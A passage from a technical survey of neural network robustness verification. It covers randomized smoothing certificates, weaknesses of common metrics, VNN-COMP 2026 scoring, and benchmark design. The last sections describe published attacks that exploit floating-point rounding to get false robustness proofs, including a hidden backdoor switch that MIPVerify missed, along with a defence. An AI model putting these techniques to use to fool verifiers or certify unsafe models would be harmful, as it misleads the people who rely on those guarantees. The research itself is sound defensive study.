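In the example, a shift of 0.5 reduces the share from 90% to 61%, and a shift of 0.64 reduces it to 50%, where another class can tie. Every other base classifier with the same p keeps at least this share under the same shift, so the proof needs no other assumption about f. Cohen and colleagues also proved that p alone cannot justify a larger radius, because the classifier with the flat boundary changes its answer just beyond R.

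Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the certification program estimates it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most frequent class as A.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for A. New copies are necessary because A may have led the first vote by luck.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p from this count. The bound exceeds the true p with a probability of at most α = 0.001.
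4. If the bound is above 0.5, put it into the formula in place of p and report A and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

If the classifier labels 90,000 of the 100,000 copies as A, the lower bound is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.63. The same share of 1,000 copies gives a radius of only 0.55.

The formula treats all the other votes as if they went to one rival. A more precise version uses the runner-up's probability, q:

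R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this version can certify an input even when no class has a majority. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.45 and q = 0.2, the radius is 0.18, whereas the simpler procedure abstains.

### A ceiling on the radius

Even a unanimous vote cannot show that p is exactly 1. If all n copies vote for A, the lower bound on p is α^(1/n), because any smaller p would produce a unanimous vote with a probability below α. For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this bound is 0.99993, so the radius can be at most

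σΦ⁻¹(0.001^(1/100,000)) ≈ 3.81σ.

With σ = 0.5, the program cannot report a radius above 1.91, even for a classifier that gives every input the same answer and is therefore robust at any distance. Raising this limit to 2.5 (5σ) would take about 24 million noisy copies per image.

More noise also increases the largest radius that can be certified, but it makes images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues achieved 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.25, and clean accuracy was 67%. At a radius of 3, the best choice was σ = 1, which gave 12% certified and 44% clean accuracy. A radius of 1 allows an attacker to change one pixel by 255 intensity levels or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

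Each ImageNet certificate took 110 seconds. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies and took 0.15 seconds with 100. The prediction program abstains when the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by moving an image to a point inside the certified radius where two classes almost tie. The program may then abstain, because the certificate only protects against wrong answers.

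### How the premises differ from those of a proof

| | Deterministic proof | Smoothing certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | The original network, f | The majority vote, g |
| Changes covered | Usually up to ε in each input value | Any change with a Euclidean length below R |
| Chance of error | None, if the verifier is correct | At most α per input, if the noise follows the stated distribution |
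| Demands on the network | The verifier must support its layers | No answer may depend on earlier inputs or answers |
| If certification fails | A complete verifier can supply a counterexample | The question stays open |

The difference in the first row matters in practice because, as Cullen and colleagues explain, smoothing certifies the smoothed classifier. The original network may misclassify an image well inside R even when the certificate is correct. A user has to deploy the vote to benefit from the certificate, and every deployed vote is an estimate with its own chance of error. Suppose the certification and prediction programs both use α = 0.001. For any given altered image inside the radius, the chance that the certificate is for class A and the prediction program returns another class is then at most 0.2%.

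The error probability applies to each input separately, so the expected number of false certificates among 10,000 is at most ten. *LipNeXt* (2026), which scales a deterministic method to billion-parameter networks, argues that even an error rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that a lower rate would require many more noisy copies.

The second point is weaker than it sounds. In the example with 90,000 votes, lowering α from one in a thousand to one in ten million reduces the radius only from 0.632 to 0.627 and requires no extra copies. The ceiling on the radius falls from 3.81σ to 3.60σ. With the smaller α, the chance of any false certificate among 10,000 is at most 0.1%. The stronger objection in *LipNeXt* is that smoothing needs thousands of runs per image.

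The theorem behind smoothing has an ordinary proof. If p is at least 0.9 and σ is 0.5, for example, then g is robust within a radius of 0.64. But the program estimates p from random noisy copies of the input, so it can certify a false property and is not sound in the strict sense. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, classify smoothing as an "approximate" method, whose random radii are sound with probability 1 − α. Smoothing is also incomplete, because g may be robust beyond the radius computed from p, and using more noisy copies only improves the estimate of p.

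### The trouble with average certified radius

Researchers often summarise a smoothed classifier by its average certified radius, the mean radius over the test images, with misclassified images counting as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) shows that a useless classifier can score well on this measure.

They imagine a test set with two equally common classes, σ = 1 and α = 0.001. A constant classifier always gives the same answer, so it is right on half the images and its votes are unanimous. A second classifier is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image. Their average radii depend on the number of noisy copies:

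| Copies per image | Constant classifier | 90% classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

With more than 200 copies, the constant classifier always scores higher. At the usual 100,000 copies, it scores 1.91, while the other classifier, which gets every image right, cannot score above 1.28.

This happens because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds as much to the radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. An image with p below one half contributes nothing, so raising p has no effect unless it passes one half.

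To test whether this had influenced the field, Sun and colleagues trained for easy images. They discarded hard images partway through training, used images with large radii more often, and searched for noise that would still fool the network. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, this raised the average radius from 0.562 with plain training on noisy images to 0.760, slightly above the previous best of 0.757. Accuracy at radius 0 fell from 68.7% to 59.3%, but certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5 rose from 9.4% to 29.0%. Such methods improve robustness at large radii, but the average radius doesn't show what they lose on hard images.

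Sun and colleagues also surveyed papers from leading machine-learning conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten customised the network and claimed the best results to date. Seven of those ten based the claim on average radius, even though their certified accuracy was not better at every radius. Instead of average radius, they recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius across all values of σ, and the distribution of p over the test images.

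Certified accuracy has a milder form of the same weakness. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that a constant classifier certifies all its correct answers at every radius, and recommends reading certified accuracy together with ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, a constant classifier would score 10%. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues, plain noise training with σ = 1 did worse at a radius of 2, certifying only 6.0% of images.

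Smoothing results at fixed radii can be roughly compared with those of deterministic methods. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of 0.43, and changing them by 8/255 moves it 1.74. Smoothing certificates at radii of 0.5 and 1.75 therefore cover all changes of up to 2/255 and 8/255 per value, respectively. The highest certified accuracies that Sun and colleagues report at these radii are 59.3% and 23.1%, compared with about 64% and 35% for the best deterministic methods at 2/255 and 8/255. This comparison disadvantages smoothing, because its certificates also cover many larger changes to individual pixels.

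### Rounding errors in the noise

The theorem assumes that a computer can add noise to an image exactly. In practice, the computer rounds every sum to a number it can store, and Voráček and Hein (2022) show in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* that this rounding can make a certificate badly wrong.

Their simplest example has one input value, x, and a fixed number, a = 210/255. The base classifier subtracts a from x, adds it back, and returns class 1 if the result equals x. In exact arithmetic, the result always equals x. In rounded arithmetic, the test passes reliably only if x came from adding noise to a. With σ = 0.5, all 100,000 noisy copies of a passed, but only 46% of the noisy copies of 0 did, so the smoothed classifier classifies a and 0 differently. The standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.9 around a, and a more cautious confidence bound still gives 1.26.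 Both radii are wrong because they include 0, which is only 0.82 from a.

The theorem works because the noisy copies of two neighbouring images overlap, so votes around one image are evidence about the other. But rounding leaves traces that can reveal which image a copy came from. Voráček and Hein estimate that, for many CIFAR-10 images, one can find a neighbour within 2/255 such that at most about two in ten million noisy copies of the image could also have come from the neighbour.

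Voráček and Hein used this effect to build a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at a radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images grouped into two classes, even though every image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A company that knew the test images in advance could fake certificates the same way. For ordinary networks, however, Voráček and Hein found no substantial difference between the standard certificates and corrected ones.

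Their correction avoids the rounded addition by drawing the noisy pixel values directly from a grid with steps of 1/255, using random integers and precisely computed probabilities. With the same noise reused for all images, certification took 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.82. At σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 50.2% with either method. "Sound" in their title means that the stated error probability of 0.001 holds, which is a weaker meaning than the one used in formal methods.

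Jin and colleagues, whose paper mainly concerns rounding in deterministic methods, also attacked smoothing on images of handwritten zeros and ones. Using only 100 noisy copies and σ = 7, they reported adversarial examples inside the certified radius for up to 21.11% of certified images. The rate was 4.79% with 10,000 copies. When they also changed σ to 1, the attack succeeded on one image out of 2,115.

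Voráček and Hein could not reproduce these results and suspect that they reflect chance. Jin and colleagues accepted a simple majority vote as proof that the answer had changed, without checking that the lead was statistically reliable. They also tried up to 1,000 altered versions of each image, so some close votes would flip by chance. The lower success rate with more copies fits this explanation. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rate relates to α. The constructed classifiers are therefore better evidence that rounding can invalidate a smoothing certificate.

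### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly tries to make smoothing more accurate or reduce the computation it needs. Several earlier methods removed the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and then classified the cleaned image. One of these took 52 minutes to certify a single ImageNet image using 10,000 noisy copies.

*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) combined the two steps by training one network to represent clean and noisy versions of an image similarly, so that it can classify a noisy copy in a single pass. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy was 5.3% higher on average than that of a leading diffusion-based method, and up to 11.6% higher at large radii, with about 85 times less computation. The network serves as the base classifier in the procedure of Cohen and colleagues, so the certificate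 means the same thing.

The same is not true of the method that *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) proposes for small devices. It approximates most of the network by a linear function around the image, uses this to estimate how noise would affect the scores, fits a simple probability distribution to the result, and draws its samples from that distribution. This avoids running the network on thousands of noisy copies of the image, and the method was up to 494 times faster than standard smoothing on these devices.

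Lin and colleagues report higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and offer a theoretical justification for their certificates. But the confidence bound applies to the fitted distribution, so α does not cover any difference between that distribution and the network's real votes. The linear approximation also assumes small noise. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image typically has a Euclidean length of about 28, more than 40 times the radius in the worked example. The reported accuracies are therefore not directly comparable with those from standard smoothing.

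### Probabilistic tools in the verification competition

Some VNN-COMP entries also offer probabilistic guarantees, though not through smoothing. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 entry NNV, from Vanderbilt University, normally searches for counterexamples and then computes a set that contains every possible output. Its conformal prediction option scales better to large networks but gives "only probabilistic guarantees". The same group's Python successor, n2v, also offers conformal inference, and came eighth in its first competition.

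In its simplest form, a conformal method runs the network on randomly chosen inputs and records how far each output is from a predicted value. If the largest of 999 deviations is d, the deviation for one more input drawn the same way is at most d with at least 99.9% probability. If every output within d of the prediction satisfies the property, the property very probably holds for that new input.

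A conformal guarantee is weaker than a smoothing certificate in one important respect. Smoothing has a small chance of error, but if its estimate of p is valid, the certificate covers every input within the radius. The conformal guarantee covers a randomly drawn input, so it allows rare counterexamples, which are what an attacker looks for. However, it applies to the original network, which is the one a competition instance specifies.

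SobolBox came twelfth. Its developer calls its UNSAT answers "high-confidence but unsound", and the tool does not calculate an error probability. On benchmarks with binary inputs and outputs, it never returns UNSAT, because its random search cannot prove that a property holds everywhere.

The scoring rules treat all these answers like proofs. A correct UNSAT earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, so an UNSAT answer with error probability q scores 10 − 160q points on average. Answering UNSAT therefore has a positive expected score whenever q is below 6.25%. The actual threshold is higher, because a false UNSAT loses points only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

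## Solved-instance scores, and why they do not convert to certified accuracy

Papers from the formal-methods community usually report how many instances a verifier solves within a time limit and how long it takes. A verifier solves an instance by proving the property or finding a counterexample. Certified accuracy counts only the proofs, so the same run produces two different percentages.

### Running times and cactus plots

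Average running times are hard to interpret because some instances are still unsolved when the program reaches its time limit, and so have no running time. Researchers often count these instances at the full limit, which makes the average depend on the limit they chose.

A cactus plot avoids this problem. For each tool, one sorts the solved instances from fastest to slowest and plots running time against the number of instances solved. Suppose there are six instances, each with a 60-second limit. Tool A solves four of them, in 1, 2, 3 and 50 seconds, and tool B solves five, in 20 seconds each. A's curve starts lower, while B's extends further. The plot shows that A is the better choice with a limit of 10 seconds (three instances to none) and B with a limit of 30 (five to three).

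The plot does not show whether A's four instances are among B's five. It also treats proofs and counterexamples alike.

### The scoring rules of VNN-COMP 2026

In the 2026 competition, a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and lost 150 for an incorrect answer. It earned nothing for a timeout, an error or the answer "unknown". If two tools disagreed, the one that reported a violation had to provide a valid counterexample.

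The organisers then scored each tool on a benchmark as a percentage of the best tool's points, counting negative totals as zero. A tool's final score was the sum of its benchmark scores. Four of the results on SoundnessBench, the set of 60 instances with hidden counterexamples, show the effect of these rules.

| Tool | Correct | Incorrect | Points | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 53 | 0 | 530 | 100 |
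| α,β-CROWN | 59 | 1 | 440 | 83.0 |
| PyRAT | 21 | 0 | 210 | 39.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 27 | 8 | −930 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN solved six more instances than Vibecheck but lost first place on this benchmark because of one incorrect answer. PyRAT left 39 instances open and still beat NeuralSAT, which had more correct answers.

Speed matters only for meeting the time limit. On the first ACAS Xu instance, the tool nnenum took about 1 second and NNV took 98, and both earned 10 points. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers dropped the speed bonus used in earlier competitions in 2024. The people who propose a benchmark set its time limits, which should total at most six hours. For the 186 ACAS Xu instances, that leaves 116 seconds each.

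The participating teams also vote on the benchmarks. Those that at least half the teams vote for form the regular track, and others with at least one vote form the extended track. In 2026, the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and the extended track had six benchmarks with 245 instances.

Competing teams propose many of the benchmarks, which could give their own tools an advantage. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks in the regular track. However, α,β-CROWN scored below 100 on only three regular benchmarks, and all three were among those seven.

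### The 2026 ranking

The table gives the results for the regular track, as reported by Ladner and colleagues.

| Place | Tool | Score | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
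| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 878 | 898 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 1,026 | 1,022 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 632 | 1,045 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 799 | 759 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 683 | 695 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 204 | 355 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 254 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT also took the first three places in the extended track, with 600, 574 and 478 points.

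The tools rank differently by score than by solved instances. Bright solved more instances than NNV and CORA but finished behind both, because 937 of its 2,048 came from one benchmark, safeNLP. That benchmark tests small networks that classify sentences, and its 1,080 instances make up almost a third of the regular track. Normalisation gives it the same weight as a control systems benchmark with 12 instances, so a correct answer on the smaller benchmark adds 90 times as much to the score as one on safeNLP.

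α,β-CROWN also won in 2024 and 2025, but other places change more. NeuralSAT came eighth in 2024, second in 2025 and fourth in 2026. Small changes to the rules can matter as well. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, tried an alternative scoring scheme that would have made NNV and nnenum swap fifth and sixth place.

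### How far a simple tool gets

SuperSimple has no branch and bound, yet it solved 1,551 instances, 49% as many as α,β-CROWN's 3,164. This comparison makes SuperSimple look stronger than it is, because 823 of the 1,551 came from the safeNLP benchmark. On the other 23 benchmarks, SuperSimple solved 728 of 2,293 instances (32%) and α,β-CROWN solved 2,084 (91%).

Most of the gap is in the proofs. SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. A standard attack therefore finds most of the competition's counterexamples, but the proofs usually need more than one pass of bound propagation.

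Kaulen entered SuperSimple partly to identify benchmarks that have become too easy to distinguish between modern tools. It solved 149 of 150 instances on a malware-classification benchmark and came second, but it proved none of the 400 instances on the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, largely because of how the α,β-CROWN team had chosen them.

### Comparisons outside the competition

Competition entrants know the benchmarks in advance and can tune their tools to them. In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (2024), König, Bosman and colleagues instead ran eight complete verifiers with default settings, as a user who doesn't tune them would. They tested the verifiers on 79 image classifiers from the literature, using 100 images per network and a limit of one hour per instance. The experiments took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

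No verifier was best on every kind of network. The table shows how many of 2,500 instances each of three GPU-based verifiers solved on ReLU networks, at a perturbation radius of 0.012.

| Verifier | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 2,247 | 1,828 |
| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 1,639 |
| BaDNB | 1,188 | 2,332 |

BaDNB, part of the OVAL framework, did poorly on digits because it did not support some networks or stopped with other technical errors. The number of solved instances therefore partly measures how many file formats and layer types a program can handle.

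A count of solved instances also hides whether a tool can do anything the others cannot. König and colleagues measured this with the marginal contribution,

MC(v) = s(V) − s(V without v),

where V is the set of verifiers, v is one of them and s is the number of instances that at least one verifier in a set solves. On handwritten digits, β-CROWN solved the most instances but had a marginal contribution close to zero, because the other two together solved almost all the same ones.

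This measure can undervalue two good tools with similar strengths, since each makes the other look dispensable. König and colleagues therefore also calculated the Shapley value, which averages a tool's contribution over every order in which the tools could join the set. β-CROWN then received 42% of the credit, MN-BaB 39% and BaDNB 19%.

Tools that solve different instances can be worth combining. On CIFAR-10, the CPU-based verifiers Neurify and VeriNet solved 915 and 841 instances, respectively, with an hour per instance. Running each for half an hour per instance would have solved 963 with the same total computing time.

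When König and colleagues applied these measures to the 2022 competition, β-CROWN dominated the other GPU-based tools much more clearly than in their own experiments. They think the main reason is that the competition tested local robustness on only 17 image classifiers. Tuning by the developers may also have contributed. The competition ranking is good evidence of what a well-tuned tool can do on the chosen benchmarks, but weaker evidence of which tool will work best on a new network.

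More recently, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight general software verifiers on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a benchmark of 912 problems about neural network code. These tools analyse the program that performs the calculations, including its rounded arithmetic.

### Solved instances and robust images

König and colleagues' experiments also show that the share of solved instances can differ greatly from the share of robust images. The table combines the results of the three GPU-based verifiers on the same ReLU networks.

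| | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 92.3% | 94.6% |
| Proved robust | 87.2% | 4.1% |
| Counterexample found | 5.1% | 90.5% |
| Unsolved | 7.7% | 5.4% |

The verifiers solved slightly more of the CIFAR-10 instances but proved robustness for hardly any of those images. A network that fails on almost every image can still have a high solve rate, because an instance counts as solved whether the verifier proves or disproves robustness.

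In the competition, α,β-CROWN scored 100 on a traffic-sign benchmark with 36 counterexamples and no proofs, and 100 on the VGGNet16 benchmark with 18 proofs and no counterexamples. A score of 100 means only that no other tool earned more points on that benchmark.

### How benchmark designers choose instances

Designers of competition benchmarks often select images by difficulty, which König and colleagues did not do. An instance that every tool solves in a second, or that none can solve, does not help to rank the tools. Removing such instances makes a better contest, but the solve rate then no longer indicates how robust the network is.

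For the vision-transformer benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team started with the CIFAR-10 test set and a perturbation radius of 1/255. They removed every image for which an attack with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts found a counterexample, and every image that a simple form of bound propagation could easily prove robust. From the rest, they drew 100 at random for each of two networks and set a limit of 100 seconds.

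α,β-CROWN proved 123 of these 200 instances (61.5%) and ACT proved all 200. Neither percentage can be a certified accuracy. The two networks classify only 59.78% and 62.21% of unperturbed test images correctly, so no sound verifier could certify 100% of the test set. The filter removed both the images that are clearly not robust and those that clearly are, and the solve rate describes only what was left between them.

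A tool's score also depends on which other tools take part. On this benchmark, α,β-CROWN's 123 proofs scored 61.5 because ACT proved every instance, but they would have scored 100 without ACT. ACT's answers all counted as correct because no tool found a counterexample to any of them, but the filter had removed most of the images that could have exposed a false proof.

For the CIFAR-100 benchmark, the same team removed images that CROWN could verify. This largely explains why SuperSimple, which relies on CROWN and a tighter version of it, proved none of the 200 instances. CROWN would have certified the removed images on the complete test set, so zero proofs on the benchmark do not mean zero certified accuracy. The team kept some images with counterexamples, about 18% of the benchmark, to help detect unsound tools.

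Other designers decide in advance how many instances will have a counterexample. In the SAT ReLU benchmark, half of the 100 instances are built to have one, so a perfect verifier would produce exactly 50 proofs.

ReluSplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more ReLUs whose state is uncertain. The network's true robust accuracy therefore stays the same, but the new network is harder to verify, so verifiers may solve fewer instances.

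### The Challenging Certified Training benchmark

Kaulen's Challenging Certified Training benchmark allows a direct comparison because results for the complete test sets are available alongside the competition results. The complete-test-set results come from Kaulen's 60,000 runs of α,β-CROWN, one for each test image and each of six classifiers trained with MTL-IBP, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per run. The table's figures are percentages of the test set, and "wide" marks a version of the network with wider layers.

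| Network | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Range of true robust accuracy | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 66.04–72.62 | 93.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wide | 60.28 | 14.33 | 60.28–74.61 | 85.67 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 35.49–36.83 | 98.66 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wide | 34.60 | 1.32 | 34.60–35.92 | 98.68 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 27.81–30.17 | 97.64 |
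| TinyImageNet, 1/255, wide | 28.35 | 4.01 | 28.35–32.36 | 95.99 |

The first network's true robust accuracy lies between 66.04% and 72.62%, depending on how many of the timed-out images are robust. The wide network has a lower certified accuracy but more than twice as many timeouts, so it could be more robust.

Even on complete test sets, the solve rate is a poor guide to certified accuracy. The two networks at 8/255 have the highest solve rates, about 98.7%, but their certified accuracy is little more than half that of the first network. At this larger radius, many images have counterexamples, which are often quick to find.

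For the competition, Kaulen sorted each network's images by how long α,β-CROWN had taken on them. He drew two images that had taken up to 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds and three that had timed out. Under the original limit, α,β-CROWN therefore solves seven of the ten instances for every network. Its solve rate is 70% both for the network with a certified accuracy of 66.04% and for the one with 27.81%.

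Hard images make up a far larger share of the sample than of the test sets. Timeouts are 30% of the instances for each network, compared with 1.32% to 14.33% of the test images. This suits Kaulen's purpose of measuring progress on the cases that slow down research on certified training. He argues that better training has limited practical value if nobody can compute the resulting guarantees in a reasonable time.

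In the competition itself, where time limits were shorter and averaged six minutes, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 instances (63%), with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. Vibecheck solved 33. On one instance that α,β-CROWN left unsolved, Vibecheck found a counterexample in about four seconds, so a timeout is weak evidence that an image is robust. The upper end of each range in the table may therefore be well above the true value.

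### What researchers would have to publish

Certified accuracy is undefined for some properties. The ACAS Xu rules, for example, involve no test set or correct labels. Converting a solved-instance score to certified accuracy makes sense only for local robustness around labelled images, with one network and one perturbation radius.

For such a network, machine-learning papers often give enough information to estimate the solve rate. If a paper reports certified accuracy and accuracy under attack on the same test set, the attack has refuted every image outside the second figure. The solve rate is then at least

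certified accuracy + (100% − accuracy under attack).

For the CIFAR-10 networks that CTBENCH tested with MN-BaB at 2/255, this gives a solve rate of 96.7% for MTL-IBP and 99.9% for IBP, even though the IBP network's certified accuracy is 8.4 points lower.

Conversion in the other direction requires more information. Suppose that a designer starts with N test images and removes those that the network misclassifies, those that an attack refutes and E images that a simple method proves robust. H images remain. If a verifier proves a share p of a random sample from these H images, and would also prove the easy ones, then

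certified accuracy ≈ (E + pH)/N.

Two imaginary networks, each with 1,000 test images, show how much the missing numbers matter.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | 380 | 400 |
| Refuted by the attack | 200 | 500 |
| Easily proved (E) | 250 | 10 |
| Remaining (H) | 170 | 90 |
| Share of the sample proved (p) | 60% | 60% |
| Estimated certified accuracy | 35.2% | 6.4% |

A paper that reported only the 60% would make the networks look equally robust. The description of the vision-transformer benchmark gives the clean accuracy of both networks but not how many images each filter removed, so nobody can fill in this table from it.

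If the designer sampled by difficulty, as Kaulen did, each category needs its own weight:

certified accuracy ≈ Σ (N_k/N)·p_k,

where N_k is the number of test images in category k and p_k is the share of its sampled instances that the verifier proves. Counterexamples do not count towards p_k, so the results must separate them from proofs.

Suppose a new verifier matches α,β-CROWN on the first CIFAR-10 network and also proves one of the three earlier timeouts. The solve rate on the ten instances rises from 70% to 80%, but the estimated certified accuracy rises by only a third of 6.58%, or 2.2 percentage points. For the standard network at 8/255, the same result would add 0.4 points.

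Such an estimate would also be very uncertain. With one success in three, a 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 1% to 91%, so the gain for the first network could be from 0.1 to 6 points. A usable conversion therefore needs larger samples as well as the category sizes. The simplest solution would be to publish the answer and running time for every image in the test set, or for a large random sample, along with the time limit and hardware. Anyone could then calculate both the solve rate and the certified accuracy for that time limit or any shorter one.

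## Soundness in real arithmetic and on actual hardware

Solved-instance scores and certified accuracy both count proofs, and the usual definition of a sound verifier assumes exact arithmetic. Computers round the result of almost every calculation, both in the verifier and in the network. The claim that a network is robust at some input can therefore mean three things:

- The property holds for the network as a mathematical function, evaluated without rounding.
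- A verifier has proved the property for that function, and its own rounding cannot have invalidated the proof.
- The property holds for the program that runs the network on a particular machine.

A verifier has theoretical soundness if everything it proves is true of the network computed in exact real arithmetic, even though the verifier rounds its own calculations. It has practical soundness if everything it proves is also true of the network as it runs on actual hardware.

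### How rounding changes an answer

A 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 100,000,000, the numbers that this format can store are 8 apart, so a computer rounds 100,000,001 back to 100,000,000. The order of operations then determines the result:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

The exact answer is 1. With 64-bit numbers, which keep 53 binary digits, both orders give 1, but the same error occurs once the large number exceeds about 9 × 10¹⁵.

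Suppose a network calculates this sum, c, and has a margin of 2c − 1. The margin is 1 in exact arithmetic, so the network is robust. On a machine that adds before it subtracts, the margin is −1 and the network gives the wrong answer for every input.

A file that describes a network usually does not specify the order in which numbers are added. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and combine the partial results, and different programs split them differently. In ordinary networks, the order changes the scores only slightly, so it matters mainly where two classes almost tie.

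### Images at the edge of a proof

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched systematically for such near-ties. They trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 and targeted MIPVerify, a complete verifier that translates a ReLU network into a mixed-integer problem for Gurobi to solve.

Jia and Rinard started with a test image that MIPVerify had proved robust and darkened it until they reached a brightness at which the proof still succeeded but failed at a brightness less than one ten-millionth lower. They then had the verifier find the permitted input with the smallest margin, and made random changes of at most 0.0000002 to its pixels until the running network classified it differently.

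Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 images from each dataset, using five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. They found counterexamples to MIPVerify's proofs in 82 of the 320 cases. All five implementations used the same weights and verified images, but the number of counterexamples ranged from 8 to 32 out of 64, so the running program's rounding clearly mattered. The highest number came from Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors. But MIPVerify also rounds, so the experiment does not show how many of the proofs were already false in exact arithmetic.

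CROWN, an incomplete verifier, was harder to fool this way. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the darkened ones. Its bounds were loose enough to absorb rounding errors, whereas MIPVerify's exact answers left no such margin. To obtain a false proof from CROWN, Jia and Rinard had to design the network too. They set one ReLU exactly at the point where it would turn on and gave the winning class a lead of only 0.0000001. CROWN certified the network, but they found counterexamples on all five implementations. Extra layers could hide the tiny lead by scaling the scores up to an ordinary range.

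### A backdoor that the verifier missed

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (ICLR 2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues built a network containing a switch that depends on rounding. As in the example above, one unit adds a very large number, subtracts it and adds 1. When they ran the network, the 1 was added last, which gives the correct result. The solver used by MIPVerify orders the operations differently and loses the 1, so the verifier treated the switch as permanently off.

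Zombori and colleagues tested 8,500 combinations of settings with the solvers Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK, and MIPVerify missed the counterexamples every time. Because a weight of 10¹⁷ would look suspicious, they also replaced it with a product of smaller weights across 20 or 50 layers. With 50 layers, the weights need to average only about 2. MIPVerify missed the counterexamples in almost all of these cases too.

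They then added the switch to a digit classifier that Wong and Kolter had trained to be verifiable. If the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network adds one to its answer, so a 3 becomes a 4. That pixel is black in every image of the dataset, so ordinary test images never activate the backdoor. But at a radius of 0.1, an attacker can activate it in every image, so the network's true robust accuracy is zero. MIPVerify reported that attacks could succeed on only 4.38% of images, the same figure as for the original network.

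Here the proofs were false even in exact arithmetic, where the backdoor also works. MIPVerify therefore lacked theoretical soundness. In preliminary tests on the same backdoored classifier, three other verifiers also gave false proofs:

| Verifier | False proofs | Images tested |
|---|---|---|
| Neurify | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| nnenum | 180 | 980 |
| RefinePoly | 33 | 980 |

RefinePoly combines a mixed-integer solver with DeepPoly, whose own bounds account for rounding. A programming error may partly explain Neurify's result, since Neurify's bounds included infinite and undefined values. A fifth tool, ReluVal, detected the problem in a simple version of the network but could not read the classifier.

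Zombori and colleagues also found a defence that takes little computation. They changed every weight at random by up to one part in a billion, which left the classifier's accuracy at 98.11%. The large numbers then typically differed by around 100 million instead of cancelling exactly, so losing the 1 no longer mattered. About half of such changes disable the backdoor, and a proof for the changed network is then correct. In a case where the backdoor still worked, MIPVerify detected it on 98.3% of the test images. The defence relies on the near-perfect cancellation in this particular design, and Zombori and colleagues expect other numerical attacks to be possible.

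### What outward rounding guarantees

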